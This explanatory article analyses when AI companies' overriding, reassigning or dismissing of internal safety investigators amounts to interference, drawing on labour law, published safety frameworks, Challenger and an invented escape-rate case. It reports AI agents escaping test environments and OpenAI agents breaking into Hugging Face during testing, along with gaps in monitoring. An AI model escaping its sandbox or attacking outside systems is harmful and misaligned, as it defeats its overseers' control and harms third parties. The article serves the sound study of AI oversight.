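# When overriding, reassigning or dismissing internal AI safety investigators counts as interference

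## Who investigates safety inside an AI company, and what interference means

Companies that build advanced AI models employ people to investigate whether those models, and the companies' own practices, are dangerous. The executives who receive the findings usually also decide who keeps a job. Suppose a company dismisses a researcher while she is halfway through investigating how a model escaped its test environment. Before calling the dismissal interference, an outsider needs to know what her task was, who gave it to her, what happened to the inquiry after she left, why the company acted, and whether any law protected her work. The timing alone is not enough, because a company may dismiss a safety researcher for other reasons, such as mishandling data or doing careless work.

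### The people who investigate

The term "safety investigator" covers any employee whose work includes finding out whether a model, an incident or a company practice is dangerous or breaks the company's safety rules, though few employees have it as a job title. Evaluation researchers test what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. Alignment researchers study whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Incident investigators reconstruct what happened after something goes wrong, and they may well be evaluation or alignment researchers temporarily taken off other projects.

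Job titles are a poor guide to who investigates safety, partly because companies reorganise. In August 2026, Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* relayed a report that OpenAI had divided its preparedness work, the assessment of severe risks from its models, among senior staff in different teams, with biology and cyberattacks as separate areas. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. Whichever account is right, someone can keep doing safety work after losing the title, so her tasks in the weeks before a dismissal matter more than her department's name.

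Other people judge the evidence that the researchers gather. Large developers publish a safety framework, which sets out how the company assesses and manages severe risks from its models and who makes the decisions. An officer or a committee makes sure that staff follow it. An officer who reports to the chief executive, and has to tell them that a launch would break the framework, is as exposed to interference as any researcher. OpenAI has several bodies involved in safety. Three researchers it dismissed in the autumn of 2026 addressed an open letter to its board, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

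A company cannot dismiss or reassign outside evaluators, but they depend on employees whom it can. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI investigated, engaged advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and let in researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the range of dates they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The visitors could not pull records from OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and relied on its staff to supply the data they requested. They spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the published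 report except the scope and terms of the work.

An inquiry like that depends on someone inside the company to keep it running. Tomek Korbak was the technical point of contact. OpenAI later dismissed him and two other researchers, for reasons he disputes in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The Wall Street Journal reported in *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* that Korbak had argued internally that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. A company can stall an inquiry by removing such a contact partway through, even if it leaves its agreement with the evaluators unchanged.

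Whether tight terms count as interference is debatable. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that OpenAI dictated the terms and allowed the researchers only a few days on site. METR gave a more favorable account, saying that OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a much fuller set of transcripts after the team had pointed out gaps. A limit that both sides accept before the work starts narrows the inquiry and leaves questions outside it unanswered, but it is hard to call interference. Narrowing the scope after the first unwelcome finding would be easier to call interference.

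Whether blocking an investigator's work counts as interference depends largely on what the company has promised. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public, but it cannot veto METR's findings. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a lower tier of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic would therefore break its own terms if it blocked one of METR's risk findings, but not if it blocked a SecureBio report, because it reserved the right to do so.

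Pressure can also exist without anyone applying it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) counts evaluators as independent only if they hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry, though it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. Yet METR acknowledged that its staff knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but the admission is a reason to read them with some caution. This pressure did not require any improper act by OpenAI, and stronger rights for evaluators would only partly remove it. METR has asked for some of those rights. It wants private interviews with staff and, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR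 urges independent root-cause investigations*, independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents.

### Why leadership may normally overrule or remove them

Employment in the United States is at will by default. An employer may dismiss an employee for any reason or none, unless a contract or statute provides otherwise, and the employee may leave just as freely. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, the Labor Code's *Section 2922* (2024) allows either side to end a job that has no fixed length by giving the other notice. Defenders of the rule say it treats both sides equally. Critics answer that losing a salary harms a researcher much more than losing one researcher harms a company.

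Under at-will employment, a company can dismiss a safety investigator without a good reason, as long as it doesn't do so for a reason the law forbids. Employers sometimes overestimate what this rule allows. The California Chamber of Commerce warns in *May I fire someone based on at-will status?* that at-will status alone does not protect them against most wrongful termination suits or retaliation charges.

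Ordinary managerial authority covers the rest. A finding is advice unless the company has given it more force, and executives decide which models to release, which projects to fund and who works on what. There is a decent argument for this, since investigators disagree with one another and are sometimes wrong, and somebody has to weigh a risk estimate against everything else the company knows. American courts are reluctant to manage companies. In *Textile Workers v. Darlington* (1965), a dispute over a mill that closed after its workers had voted for a union, the U.S. Supreme Court described some decisions as "so peculiarly matters of management prerogative" that it did not matter whether they made business sense, though a discriminatory motive could still make them unlawful.

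The business judgment rule also protects directors. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are incorporated, courts presume that directors who made a business decision informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder who sues directors for recklessly releasing a model against the safety team's advice will therefore usually lose, unless she can show a conflict of interest, gross carelessness in gathering the facts, or bad faith.

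The rule has two limits that matter for safety findings. First, it protects directors from claims about how they ran the company, so it is not a defense when a dismissed employee sues the company under a statute. Second, the presumption depends on the directors having informed themselves. A board that reads an alarming evaluation and disagrees with it is in a stronger position than one that deliberately avoided reading it.

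### Override, interference, retaliation and obstruction

People use these words loosely in public disputes, often as degrees of the same offence. They describe different things.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate override | A decision, by someone with the authority to take it, to act against an investigator's finding while she stays in post and the finding stays on record | A chief executive reads an evaluation that recommends a month's delay, writes down why she disagrees, and releases the model |
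| Interference | An act that improperly hinders a safety investigation or influences its result | A vice president cuts off an investigator's access to the logs so that she cannot finish before the launch |
| Retaliation | An adverse action, such as dismissal, demotion or a damaging reassignment, because someone raised, reported or investigated a concern that the law or a policy protects | A company demotes a researcher because she told a regulator about a hidden incident |
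| Obstruction of justice | The crime of impeding an official proceeding or a government investigation with a culpable state of mind | A manager deletes transcripts that he knows a grand jury has demanded |

One act can fit several of these rows. If the company dismisses the researcher in the opening example to stop her inquiry, and she had already reported the incident to a regulator, the dismissal may be both interference and retaliation. It may also be obstruction if there is a federal investigation and an executive wants her gone before agents can interview her.

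Retaliation, interference and obstruction do not always occur together. A company that dismisses the researcher in anger after she has published her report has retaliated, if a law or policy protected the report, but it has not hindered her inquiry, which was already over. An executive who offers her a promotion for a milder conclusion has interfered without harming her. The manager who deletes the transcripts has punished nobody but may still be guilty of a crime. Obstruction law does not protect a purely internal inquiry when no government investigation or official proceeding is under way or in prospect, however badly the company behaves.

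The difficult word in the definition of interference is "improperly", because ordinary business decisions can also hinder an investigation. Budget cuts can slow the work, and so can moving the only person who understands a set of logs, even if her new manager has never heard of the investigation. A hindrance is usually improper because it is meant to change or bury the result, because it breaks a rule the company had accepted, or because the harm to the investigation is far out of proportion to the business reason. The law has no general formula for deciding when a hindrance is improper.

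### Motive and effect

"Interference" has no single legal meaning. Each statute that uses the word applies it to particular people and particular rights. The main difference between these laws is whether interference depends on why the employer acted or on the effect the act tends to have.

US labour law requires unlawful intent for some employer violations but not for others. The National Labor Relations Act, the 1935 statute on unions and collective action, makes it an unfair practice for an employer "to interfere with, restrain, or coerce" employees who exercise their rights to organise and act together. In the 1940s the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the test is whether the conduct reasonably tends to interfere, regardless of the employer's motive or whether the coercion worked. A neighbouring provision forbids discrimination that discourages union membership, and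 the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Labor Board v. Brown* (1965) that violating it requires unlawful intent.

In *Republic Aviation v. Labor Board* (1945), a company dismissed a worker for handing out union cards during his lunch break. This broke a general ban on soliciting in the plant, which the company had adopted before any union appeared. The labour board found no bias against the union, but the Supreme Court still upheld its finding that the company had broken the law. So a sincere dismissal under a neutral rule can be interference where the statute defines interference by its effect. Dismissing a researcher under a confidentiality rule for talking to outside evaluators is analogous, though the analogy does not establish that it is interference.

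Even there, the U.S. Supreme Court has looked at more than effect. In *Darlington*, it accepted that many business decisions interfere with workers' rights to some degree, and found a violation only where the interference outweighs the business justification. In *Brown*, where employers had locked out their regular workers and carried on with temporary ones, the Court saw no basis for finding interference without evidence of hostile motive. Motive can thus matter again, even under an approach that starts from effect, when the employer's act is otherwise lawful.

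Labour law protects collective action by workers, not safety inquiries in general, and it largely excludes supervisors, which may leave out an investigator who runs a team. It is useful here as an example of how to interpret the word "interference". Other statutes take different approaches. US aviation law has its own definition for certain safety staff, and California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, grew out of a bill with two separate prohibitions. Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025) wrote in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* that the bill would bar developers from "preventing or retaliating against" employees who report catastrophic risks. Preventing a report, for example through a gag clause, is different from dismissing someone for having made one.

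### The order of questions

Public argument about a dismissal tends to start with motive. That is a bad place to start, because motive is the hardest fact to establish and its importance depends on which law applies. Someone who has to judge a case will waste less effort by asking in this order:

1. What was the investigator doing? Establish the subject of the inquiry, who authorised it, how far it had got, and which of the people behind the decision knew about it.
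2. What did leadership do? If it rejected her finding and left her in post, ask whether the person who did so had the authority and whether the finding stayed on record. A proper override may end the matter here.
3. If leadership moved or dismissed her, what happened to the inquiry? Find out whether someone competent took it over with the same access and the same records, and whether the conclusions changed.
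4. Did a law protect what she had done? The answer can depend on her job, on the content of her concern and on whom she told.
5. Why did leadership act, and would it have done the same without the inquiry? Compare the stated reason with the documents from the time and with the treatment of other employees who did similar things.
6. Was there a government investigation or official proceeding, or did the people responsible expect one? If so, what they knew and intended may turn an employment dispute into a criminal case.
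7. Did the company keep to its own rules? A broken promise of protection can support a claim, or at least a board inquiry, where no whistleblower statute reaches.

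## Deciding whether leadership may override a safety finding

An executive needs authority before acting against a safety finding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that assigns this authority, and all three leave the final decision to the company. The frameworks differ more in how much the board hears about a disagreement.

### Who has the last word

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on a covered launch. A panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group first reviews the test results, judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or designee can then accept whatever risk remains. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot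 "filibuster".

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee and the full board authority to delay a release until their safety concerns are resolved. But leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations, so the committee gets much of its information from the people it may have to overrule. OpenAI also promised the committee regular contact with the safety teams, which could help if those teams feel free to talk.

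OpenAI requires fairly little of a chief executive who rejects the group's advice. It promises to document the group's reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and recommendation. The framework does not require the chief executive to answer the group in writing or tell the board about the disagreement.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, partly fills this gap. Under it, OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would invalidate that justification. The company also promises not to deploy a model whose risk exceeds acceptable levels. The chief executive may therefore disagree with the advisory group about how large a risk is, but may not launch a model while accepting that its risk is unacceptable. California's SB 53 gives this promise legal weight by requiring large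 developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

OpenAI is replacing the older framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the older framework to rate Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

The chief executive's power to accept risk may not be enough to let development continue after that rating. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but it doesn't set out that standard. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, continued smaller work under stricter controls, restarted a large training run on August 28, and concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. It may have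 settled on a standard internally first, but outsiders have no published standard to check that conclusion against. Accepting the risk that remains after safeguards is different from waiving a requirement to halt, and the framework doesn't clearly give the chief executive the power to waive it.

The framework is also built mainly around launches, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and reward. OpenAI was still writing the rules for this.

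Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, the company's experts write a Risk Report on its models every three to six months and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. They may reject the criticism, but they must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. This rule is stronger than OpenAI's because the board receives the dissent without having to ask for it.

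The two officers need approval from both the board and the trust when their case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk. The trust can also request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic (2026) added these powers in April. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, which would make it hard to quietly soften a finding.

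The policy also has gaps. Its procedure doesn't cover a disagreement between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, so it can release a model between two of them. It must then publish a separate risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, but the duty to pass internal criticism upward applies to the Risk Report.

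Since February 2026 the policy has also separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. If an investigator wants to hold a model back until it meets the industry-wide recommendations, she may be right, but leadership usually wouldn't be breaking a promise by refusing.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework names no single decision-maker. Once a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, an internal governance body must find the safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable, adequate before general release. On paper this looks closer to a veto than anything OpenAI's advisory group has, but Google chooses the body, and the framework doesn't describe what happens when senior management disagrees with it. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a given launch followed the body's finding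 or overrode it.

### Five tests for an override

None of these frameworks lets the researcher who made a finding block a release, so overrides are a normal part of the system. Five tests help distinguish a legitimate override from interference. No statute lists them in this form, but they cover what a director would need to know to tell whether leadership weighed the finding or simply got rid of it.

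1. The person who decides has the authority, under the company's framework, to make this particular decision.
2. She has seen the finding as the investigator wrote it, including the uncertainty.
3. She records her reasons when she decides, before anyone knows how things will turn out.
4. She accepts the risk by name. "We considered safety" is not enough. The record should state what could go wrong, how likely the investigator thinks it is, and who is accepting it.
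5. The investigator stays free to escalate, through the company's complaint channels or directly to the board, and keeps the access she needs to do her work.

An override can be a terrible decision even if it passes all five tests, and failing one test does not always make it interference. An executive who forgets to write down her reasons has been careless and made it harder to defend herself later. Failing the second or fifth test is more serious, because somebody may have changed what the decision-maker knew or stopped the investigator from correcting it.

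Altering a finding is the clearest contrast to overriding one. Managers have good reasons to edit reports, since investigators make mistakes and write unclearly. When an investigator disputes a correction, the safe course is to keep her version and attach the manager's objection. If a manager changes "likely" to "possible" over her protest and sends the report up under her name, the people above him can't decide whether to override her finding, because they have never seen it.

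Withholding a finding from the board is harder to judge. Directors can't read every evaluation, so an executive who keeps a minor finding off the agenda is doing her job. Withholding a finding becomes improper if the company's rules require disclosure, if the directors have asked for it, or if she tells them something that it contradicts.

Interference is hardest to detect when leadership narrows an inquiry's scope or access, because this happens before there is a finding. If a company stops a researcher from reading the May logs, she never produces a finding from them that it would have to suppress. It helps to know when leadership imposed the limit and whether the stated reason covers everything the limit excludes. For example, a worry about trade secrets can justify hiding a model's design from an outsider, but it is a poor reason to take logs away from an employee who already knows the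 design.

A decision to accept a severe risk is rare enough to justify a page of writing, and that page protects an executive who decided honestly but turned out to be wrong. Executives may object that this paperwork slows releases and creates evidence for future plaintiffs. It does both, but the decision should still be documented.

### The Challenger launch

The classic organizational case is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared it would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. They recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA officials challenged the evidence, which was mixed,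 since hot gas had also leaked past O-rings on a warm flight.

Thiokol asked for a break to confer. During the break, Jerald Mason, a senior manager, told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers reversed the recommendation without the engineers' agreement, and Thiokol sent NASA a signed statement in favor of launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final launch decision did not know about Thiokol's original recommendation.

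Thiokol's managers had the authority to overrule their engineers, and they left a signed record. Their decision fails the second test because their conclusion replaced the engineering one, and NASA's top officials never learned of the disagreement. Mason could have let Lund's recommendation stand and told NASA that management accepted the risk anyway. That would have been an override, and NASA's top officials would have had to decide whether they accepted the risk too.

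The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had followed the rules rather than burying a warning, and that years of tolerating small amounts of O-ring damage had made the damage look normal. If she is right, a reviewer looking for bad intent that night would have found little, but would have found the problem by asking whether the engineers' recommendation reached the top unchanged.

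### The same release on two records

This case and its numbers are invented. A company wants to release an AI agent. Its investigator runs 400 long tasks in a sealed test environment. The agent tries to get around the network restrictions in 12 of them and succeeds in 4, or 1% of all the tasks. The company expects customers to run 20,000 such tasks in the first six weeks, so she predicts about 200 escapes. She recommends a six-week delay while engineers build a monitor.

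The chief executive releases the agent on schedule but caps use at 2,000 tasks for those six weeks. At a 1% rate, that means about 20 escapes. But the 1% estimate is based on only four escapes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.5%, which would mean roughly 5 to 50 escapes.

| | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| What the chief executive and the board read | The investigator's report: 4 escapes in 400 tasks, about 20 expected under the cap and perhaps as many as 50 | A vice president's summary: 12 attempts in 400 tasks, no escapes |
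| What happened to the four escapes | They stay in the report, with an engineer's note questioning one of them | The vice president relabeled them as faults in the test environment and left out the investigator's objection |
| Reasons on file | A delay would cost $30 million, and the agent will hold no customer passwords. The chief executive accepts up to 50 escapes and will withdraw the agent if there are more | "Testing found no escapes" |
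| The investigator afterwards | She keeps her access and sends her dissent to the board | She loses access to the logs on the day she asks to repeat the test |

The release date, the cap and the real danger are the same in both columns. On the first record, the override is legitimate, and it would remain so even if 30 escapes followed. On the second, the vice president interfered with the investigation. The chief executive did not override the finding, because she approved the release based on a false summary. If she knew the summary was false, she took part in the interference.

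The vice president might be right that the test environment was faulty, but he could have sent her both views and let her choose. His summary is also less reassuring than it seems. Even if none of the 400 tasks had ended in an escape, the true rate could still be around 0.75%, or 15 escapes in 2,000 tasks.

### The 2022 test of GPT-4

In 2022 Microsoft tested OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 model in a new version of Bing in India. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI's safety board had not approved the model at the time. Microsoft first denied the test, then acknowledged it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and the press covered the story.

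If the report is accurate, this was a bypass rather than an override, because the safety board had not reached a conclusion about the test that anyone could reject. Bypassing a review is worse than overruling it in one respect, because it leaves no finding on file for others to compare with later events. Whether this was also interference depends on who knew that the approval was missing. A team that misunderstood the process made a mistake, but an executive who knew, went ahead and kept quiet would have prevented an investigation from influencing the decision it was meant to inform.

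The same episode would be harder to judge under OpenAI's current rules. According to the 2022 reports, the test needed a board's approval. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and leadership can act without it, so the chief executive might have the authority to launch a model before the group has finished. The chief executive would not have the authority to skip the capability tests, because OpenAI requires them for every covered model before deployment.

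### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The reported events at OpenAI before July 2026 look more like an ordinary override. Months before the breach, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account is indirect, since Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, took it from a letter by members of Congress, who cited The New York Times. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter about the breach.

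The two employees had a point. Monitoring was not running on the model that escaped, as Constantin reported in August. When OpenAI later replayed the incident through its new monitors, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. These monitors add about 20% to the computing cost, so the executives may have faced a real trade-off, though lighter monitoring might have cost less.

An override can be wrong and still be legitimate. The executives seem to have heard the warning directly, and Constantin's description of the letter includes no accusation that they punished the two employees for it or stopped them from raising it with someone more senior. It's less clear whether the executives had the authority to override the warning, because OpenAI's framework reserves final decisions for the chief executive or a designate, and Constantin doesn't identify the executives.

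The biggest weakness is the missing record of why executives refused. The reported reason was speed. After the breach, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said monitoring was lacking because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Both explanations may be true, but they point to different failures. Executives who believed the model was harmless would have seen little risk to accept, while executives who suspected it was dangerous and were in a hurry accepted a serious one. A short note written at the time would show what they believed.

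It also matters whether monitoring was optional. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before large-scale internal deployment, and monitoring is one of the suggested safeguards. If the escaped model had that rating and the testing counted as large-scale internal deployment, the executives may have waived a rule and not just rejected advice. Greg Casar (2026), the Texas congressman who led the letter, had asked OpenAI how it classified the models, when, and who classified them. In September he complained that he still had no answer.

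Casar also pointed out that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and that the evaluations continued both times. He didn't identify anyone who read the flags and decided to continue. If nobody did, continuing was neglect rather than an override, because an override requires a decision.

On the public evidence, this looks like a badly documented override, and calling it interference would go too far. That would change if someone had kept the warnings from the advisory group or the board. A lawsuit may reveal more evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

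### What METR could see and publish

The limits on METR's inquiry are hard to call interference because OpenAI set them before the work began. But the reason for the limits still has to explain what they excluded. The intellectual property concern reported by The Wall Street Journal explains why OpenAI would withhold model designs.

It doesn't explain the dates. Casar objected that METR could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. That left out May 26, when OpenAI's agents first crossed its internet boundary, and their early use of message boards, which began that month. Casar also mentioned a reported compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13, which the inquiry didn't cover either.

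There may be an innocent explanation. A small team on a short visit couldn't have read everything, and it made sense to concentrate on the weeks around the attack. METR also may not have been the only check on the earlier events, because OpenAI promises to determine the root cause, scope and impact of safety incidents in its own investigations. The case against the company would be much stronger if it had known about the events in May when it chose the dates and had wanted to keep METR away from them, but neither Casar nor the Journal offers evidence of that.

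More broadly, Casar wanted OpenAI to release the logs, and he argued that supervised access for investigators the company had picked was no substitute. He is right that the two are different. But METR's terms guaranteed that it could publish the scope of its work, and METR listed as an open question whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. Readers of its report could therefore see roughly where the gaps were. An inquiry with wider access but undisclosed limits might have misled people more.

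Leadership seems to have overridden Korbak legitimately, at least during the internal argument about access. He made his case for wider access, lost, and kept a role in the work as METR's contact. His dismissal, after METR had published, raises separate questions.

The redactions the Journal reported are from a later project, a pilot in which METR and Redwood Research assessed OpenAI's safety systems. A redaction can be legitimate for the same reasons as any other limit, but it can also remove the evidence a reader would need to disagree with the company. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem by having outside reviewers of its Risk Reports judge whether the redactions were justified. The reviewers may also publish concerns about how the company treated them, as long as they protect confidential information. The policy requires such a review only in some cases, such as when the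 trust asks for one.

OpenAI accepted some limits on its redactions in November 2026, when it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other evaluators. Under Apollo's terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

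One of the terms could matter a great deal in a dispute over a suppressed finding. Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That is better than silence, but OpenAI still has some control over whether Apollo can publish testimony from the people most likely to know that someone had altered a report.

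## Judging a reassignment or the closing of a safety team

Suppose the company in the opening example had moved its researcher to a coding product instead of dismissing her. She would keep her salary, but nobody would find out how the model escaped. Reassignment is the hardest act to classify, because AI companies reorganise constantly, mostly for routine reasons, and an inquiry can stop as a result without anyone deciding to stop it. The same can happen when a company closes a whole team and finds everyone on it another job. A rewritten report, by contrast, leaves two versions to compare, and a dismissal clearly harms the researcher.

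### When a transfer is an adverse action

A retaliation claim requires an adverse action, and the usual threshold comes from *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006). Sheila White operated a forklift at a railway yard. After she complained that her supervisor was harassing her, the railway disciplined him but also moved her to ordinary track work, which was harder and dirtier. The railway argued that both tasks fell within her job description, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict for White. It held that an action is serious enough if it might well have dissuaded a reasonable worker from making or supporting a complaint of discrimination.

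The Court added that a reassignment is "not automatically actionable", because the harm depends on the circumstances. Leaving someone out of a lunch is normally trivial, but leaving her out of a weekly training lunch that helps her career may not be. For a safety researcher, the harm probably depends on whether she loses access to unreleased models, computing power, freedom to publish, or contact with the executives who decide on launches. Few researchers would keep quiet about an incident for fear of getting a new manager, but many more would if the last person to report one had been moved to handling customer complaints.

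Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but argued that the test gives the least protection to people with the gravest complaints, since they are the hardest to deter. This objection has some force in AI safety. A researcher who thinks a model could kill thousands of people might report it no matter what the company did to her, and on Alito's reading the company could then treat her quite badly. The majority replied that the test concerns the employer's act, not the complaint. A court should therefore ask what would deter a reasonable person in her position, however alarmed she was.

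In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court lowered the standard for a different kind of claim, that a transfer was discriminatory. The employee must show some harm to the terms or conditions of her job, but the harm need not be significant. Jatonya Muldrow, a police sergeant, had investigated public corruption in a specialised intelligence unit until a new commander wanted a man in her place. She was moved to supervising neighborhood patrols, where she kept her rank and pay but lost her regular schedule, take-home car and FBI credentials.

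*Muldrow* would help a safety investigator who says the company moved her because of her sex or race, but it doesn't directly help one who says she was moved for reporting a danger, because the Court left *White*'s higher threshold in place for retaliation. Both cases interpret Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, while whistleblower laws have their own wording. Some of those laws forbid discrimination in the "terms and conditions" of employment, which resembles the language in *Muldrow*. A whistleblower's lawyer could therefore argue for the lower threshold, though it would be unwise to rely on that argument.

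Under either threshold, a court looks at what the transfer did to the employee. If a company promotes an investigator and nobody takes over her inquiry, the inquiry ends, but she has no adverse action to complain about.

### The handover test

The most useful evidence of what happened to the investigation is whether someone took over the open inquiries. In a real handover, a named person receives the records and a list of the unanswered questions. Asking a departing researcher to put her files in a shared folder is not enough. A reviewer can compare the work under way a month before the change with the work under way a month after.

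The successor also needs the same authority and access. Suppose the old investigator read raw transcripts and could brief the board's safety committee, while the new one sees only summaries and answers to the executive in charge of the launch. The inquiry formally continues, but it is now much easier to influence.

It also matters whether the company planned the change before the concern arose. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court said that an employer need not suspend a transfer it was already planning because the employee has sued, and that going ahead is no evidence that the lawsuit caused the transfer. Dated drafts of organisation charts and budgets can therefore help an honest company show that it had already planned the change. A reviewer should check that these documents mention this investigator or team, because a general plan to "streamline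 research" could cover almost anyone.

A final consideration is whether the company treated similar teams the same way. Merging six research groups, one of which works on safety, looks less suspicious than closing the safety group alone. But a company can also hide a single vindictive transfer within a large reorganisation.

Handover and access bear mainly on interference, while planning and equal treatment bear mainly on motive, which matters more for retaliation, where proving cause has its own standards. These factors can support different conclusions. A company that planned a merger for a year but forgot to reassign an incident inquiry was probably careless, and it can repair the damage by appointing someone. If it refuses after the researcher points out the gap, carelessness is no longer a good explanation. A company that moves a researcher out of spite but gives a capable successor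 everything the researcher had may have retaliated without hindering the inquiry much.

### Meredith Whittaker at Google

In April 2019 Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, told colleagues in an internal letter that the company was retaliating against her. She had helped organise a walkout the previous November over Google's handling of sexual harassment, and she had opposed its military AI work. Whittaker wrote that just after Google scrapped an outside council on AI ethics, she learned that her role would change dramatically, and that to stay she would have to give up her AI ethics work and the AI Now Institute, a center she had co-founded at New York University to study the social effects of AI. Google denied retaliating and said it commonly reassigned employees and teams as business needs changed. Whittaker left in July.

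If her account is right, the change would probably meet the *White* threshold even at full pay. A reasonable researcher would hesitate to protest if she might lose her work in the field she was known for. Whether a law protected her protests is a separate question, and some of them concerned harassment rather than AI.

Claire Stapleton, another organiser of the walkout, said Google had told her she would lose half her team, and that it reversed the demotion, at least on paper, after she hired a lawyer. Similar complaints from two organisers make Google's explanation harder to accept, though two cases are not many and thousands of other employees walked out too. It isn't publicly known whether Google had planned the change to Whittaker's role before the walkout. The institute survived because it did not belong to Google, but it also isn't publicly known whether anyone inside the company was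 to take over her AI ethics work.

### Superalignment, Madry and Mission Alignment at OpenAI

In 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, the company dissolved the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its research, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over the alignment work.

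Here the resignations came before the closure, so it would be odd to call the closure a punishment for Leike's public criticism. A better argument for interference is that, according to Leike, his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power in the preceding months. It could be improper for a company to withhold a resource it had publicly promised a team, even if it never closed the team.

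Schulman's appointment is evidence of a handover, but it's unclear whether he got the same resources. In August 2024 Sam Altman described the 20% as a commitment to safety efforts across the whole company. That is a weaker promise to alignment researchers, since other safety work could use up the same share. OpenAI hasn't published a list of which of the team's projects continued.

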